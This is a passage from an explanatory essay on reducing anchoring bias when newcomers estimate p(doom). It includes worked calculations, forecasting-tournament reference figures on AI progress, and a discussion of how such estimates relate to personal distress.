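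The newcomer should write down the old estimate before defining the outcome, because a clearer definition alone can change the number, as it did for Aorou. Without that record, the newcomer could easily credit the whole change to the exercise. Both estimates should use the same format, either a percentage or "1 in X".

The last step is needed because results from a single session can be misleading. In the studies of prices and recessions, more than half of an anchor's immediate effect typically faded within about a week. The starting points in the fourth step are also anchors, so some of their influence should fade too. If the answers are much closer together a month later, part of the first gap was temporary.

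### A worked case

Suppose a newcomer heard 95% on a podcast and now says 60%. They go through the exercise and estimate 15% when starting from 1%, and 55% when starting from 95%. Applying the formula for the anchoring index to one person gives:

(55 − 15) / (95 − 1) = 40 / 94 ≈ 0.43

The newcomer's answer moved by a little over four-tenths of the distance between the two starting numbers. They knew the same things about AI on both days, so the starting number must have strongly influenced at least one of the answers. They could honestly report their estimate as "somewhere between 15% and 55%", and the old 60% is just above that range.

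It is tempting to take the midpoint, 35%, as the corrected estimate. But 1% and 95% may not be equally far from what the newcomer would have said without a start. Suppose that each answer is a weighted average of the start and an underlying estimate, and that the start has a weight of 0.43. Solving for the underlying estimate gives:

(15 − 0.43 × 1) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 25%

The same calculation with log-odds gives about 32%. Neither figure is the newcomer's true belief. The recession experiments showed that an anchor's influence isn't linear, and the two calculations differ only in the scale they use. Three reasonable ways to find a centre give 25, 32 and 35%, which is another reason to report a range.

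The 0.43 is also weak evidence about the newcomer's character, because Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring on one question hardly predicts anchoring on another. A small gap doesn't prove independence either, since someone who remembers answering 15% on Monday may say 20% on Thursday just to be consistent.

The next step is to look at the range of other people's estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For broader outcomes that include permanent disempowerment, the median was 10% among AI researchers in December 2024 and 25% among attendees of a summit on existential risk and AI safety in February 2026. The first three figures are below the newcomer's lower answer, and the fourth is well below the upper one.

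The newcomer might then give other people's views some weight. With a weight of 0.3 on the researchers' 10%, the two answers become 13.5% and 41.5%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The newcomer looks less anchored, but only because both answers moved towards the same outside number, so the two starts have to come before the comparison.

### A new anchor or a search for comfort

The exercise could create the anchoring it is meant to weaken. In the fourth step, a newcomer who barely noticed "95%" in a headline has to compare the probability with that number, which may increase its influence. Anyone who starts only from 1% would replace one anchor with another. Using both starting points makes their influence visible as a gap between the two estimates, but doesn't remove it.

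People who don't remember a first number have less to gain from the exercise. They could first write down an estimate without considering any starting number, then do the rest of the exercise and see whether that estimate falls inside the range.

The second danger is that people frightened by 95% want the number to fall, and may stop the exercise as soon as it does. The experiment on German politics shows how easily they could lower it, because three reasons on one side moved students' estimates whichever anchor they had seen. If only frightened people do the exercise, and they list only reassuring reasons, average p(doom) will fall whether or not the risk is low.

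Listing equal numbers of reasons on each side helps with this but doesn't guarantee a fair result. The car experts thought of twice as many objections to the high price as to the low one, probably because the low price was closer to what the car was worth. Requiring equal numbers of objections would have hidden that difference. A newcomer could write two reasons on each side and then judge how strong each one is, though wanting reassurance can affect that judgement too.

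One useful check would be to imagine having heard LeCun's figure first. A newcomer who would accept "0.01% must be too low because nobody can rule out catastrophe" from someone else should give the same reason full weight in their own exercise. Another check would be to decide in advance to report the range, even if it is higher than the old estimate.

### Errors in the reference range

The fifth step assumes that other people's estimates are worth knowing. Nobody can check their p(doom), but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers, and four of these concern AI progress. Both superforecasters and experts had thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

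| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
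| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models contributed to all four surprises, so they are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate how badly the forecasters did. Both groups still clearly underestimated AI progress, though the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

The evidence that a newcomer should reject the superforecasters' 0.38% as too low and trust the experts' 3% instead is weaker than it looks. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the short-range questions as a whole, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so forecasters did not always expect too little change. The experts were further off on both examples the institute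 gives, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air.

Faster AI progress may also have little effect on an estimate with a distant date. Suppose that extinction by AI before 2100 requires AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The probability is then the chance that such AI arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, mostly superforecasters, already gave AI roughly like this a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising the 90% to 100% would multiply their p(doom) by only 1.11:

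0.12% × (100 / 90) ≈ 0.13%

Most of the superforecasters' disagreement with more worried people is about what happens after such AI arrives, which the four questions don't directly test. But a forecaster who misjudged how quickly AI would improve may also have misjudged how controllable it would be. Faster progress would also leave less time to make AI safe, so the second probability could rise too. These are reasons to doubt the superforecasters' figure more, but they don't show what the right figure is.

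More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Until then, the range should include estimates from several groups. Each estimate should appear with its date, because a 2022 estimate predates most of the progress that surprised the forecasters.

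### Estimates and distress

Some newcomers will want to do the exercise because a high number frightens them. These experiments measured estimates, biased decisions or accuracy, so they can't show whether a person who lowers their p(doom) also feels better.

People's probability estimates may change without their fear changing. In the recession experiments, bare anchors shifted people's percentages for unemployment without a matching shift in their verbal answers. If p(doom) is similar, a newcomer could go from 60% to 30% and be just as afraid. The feared outcome is also the same at either number, and even a 15% chance of human extinction would be larger than most dangers people face in daily life.

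Distress might instead depend on how soon people expect a catastrophe, whether they think anyone can prevent it, or how often they read about it. Newcomers could learn something about their own distress by rating their worry from 0 to 10 each time they record an estimate. If the estimate falls over several weeks but the worry doesn't, the estimate probably wasn't the main source of distress, and repeating the exercise is unlikely to help.
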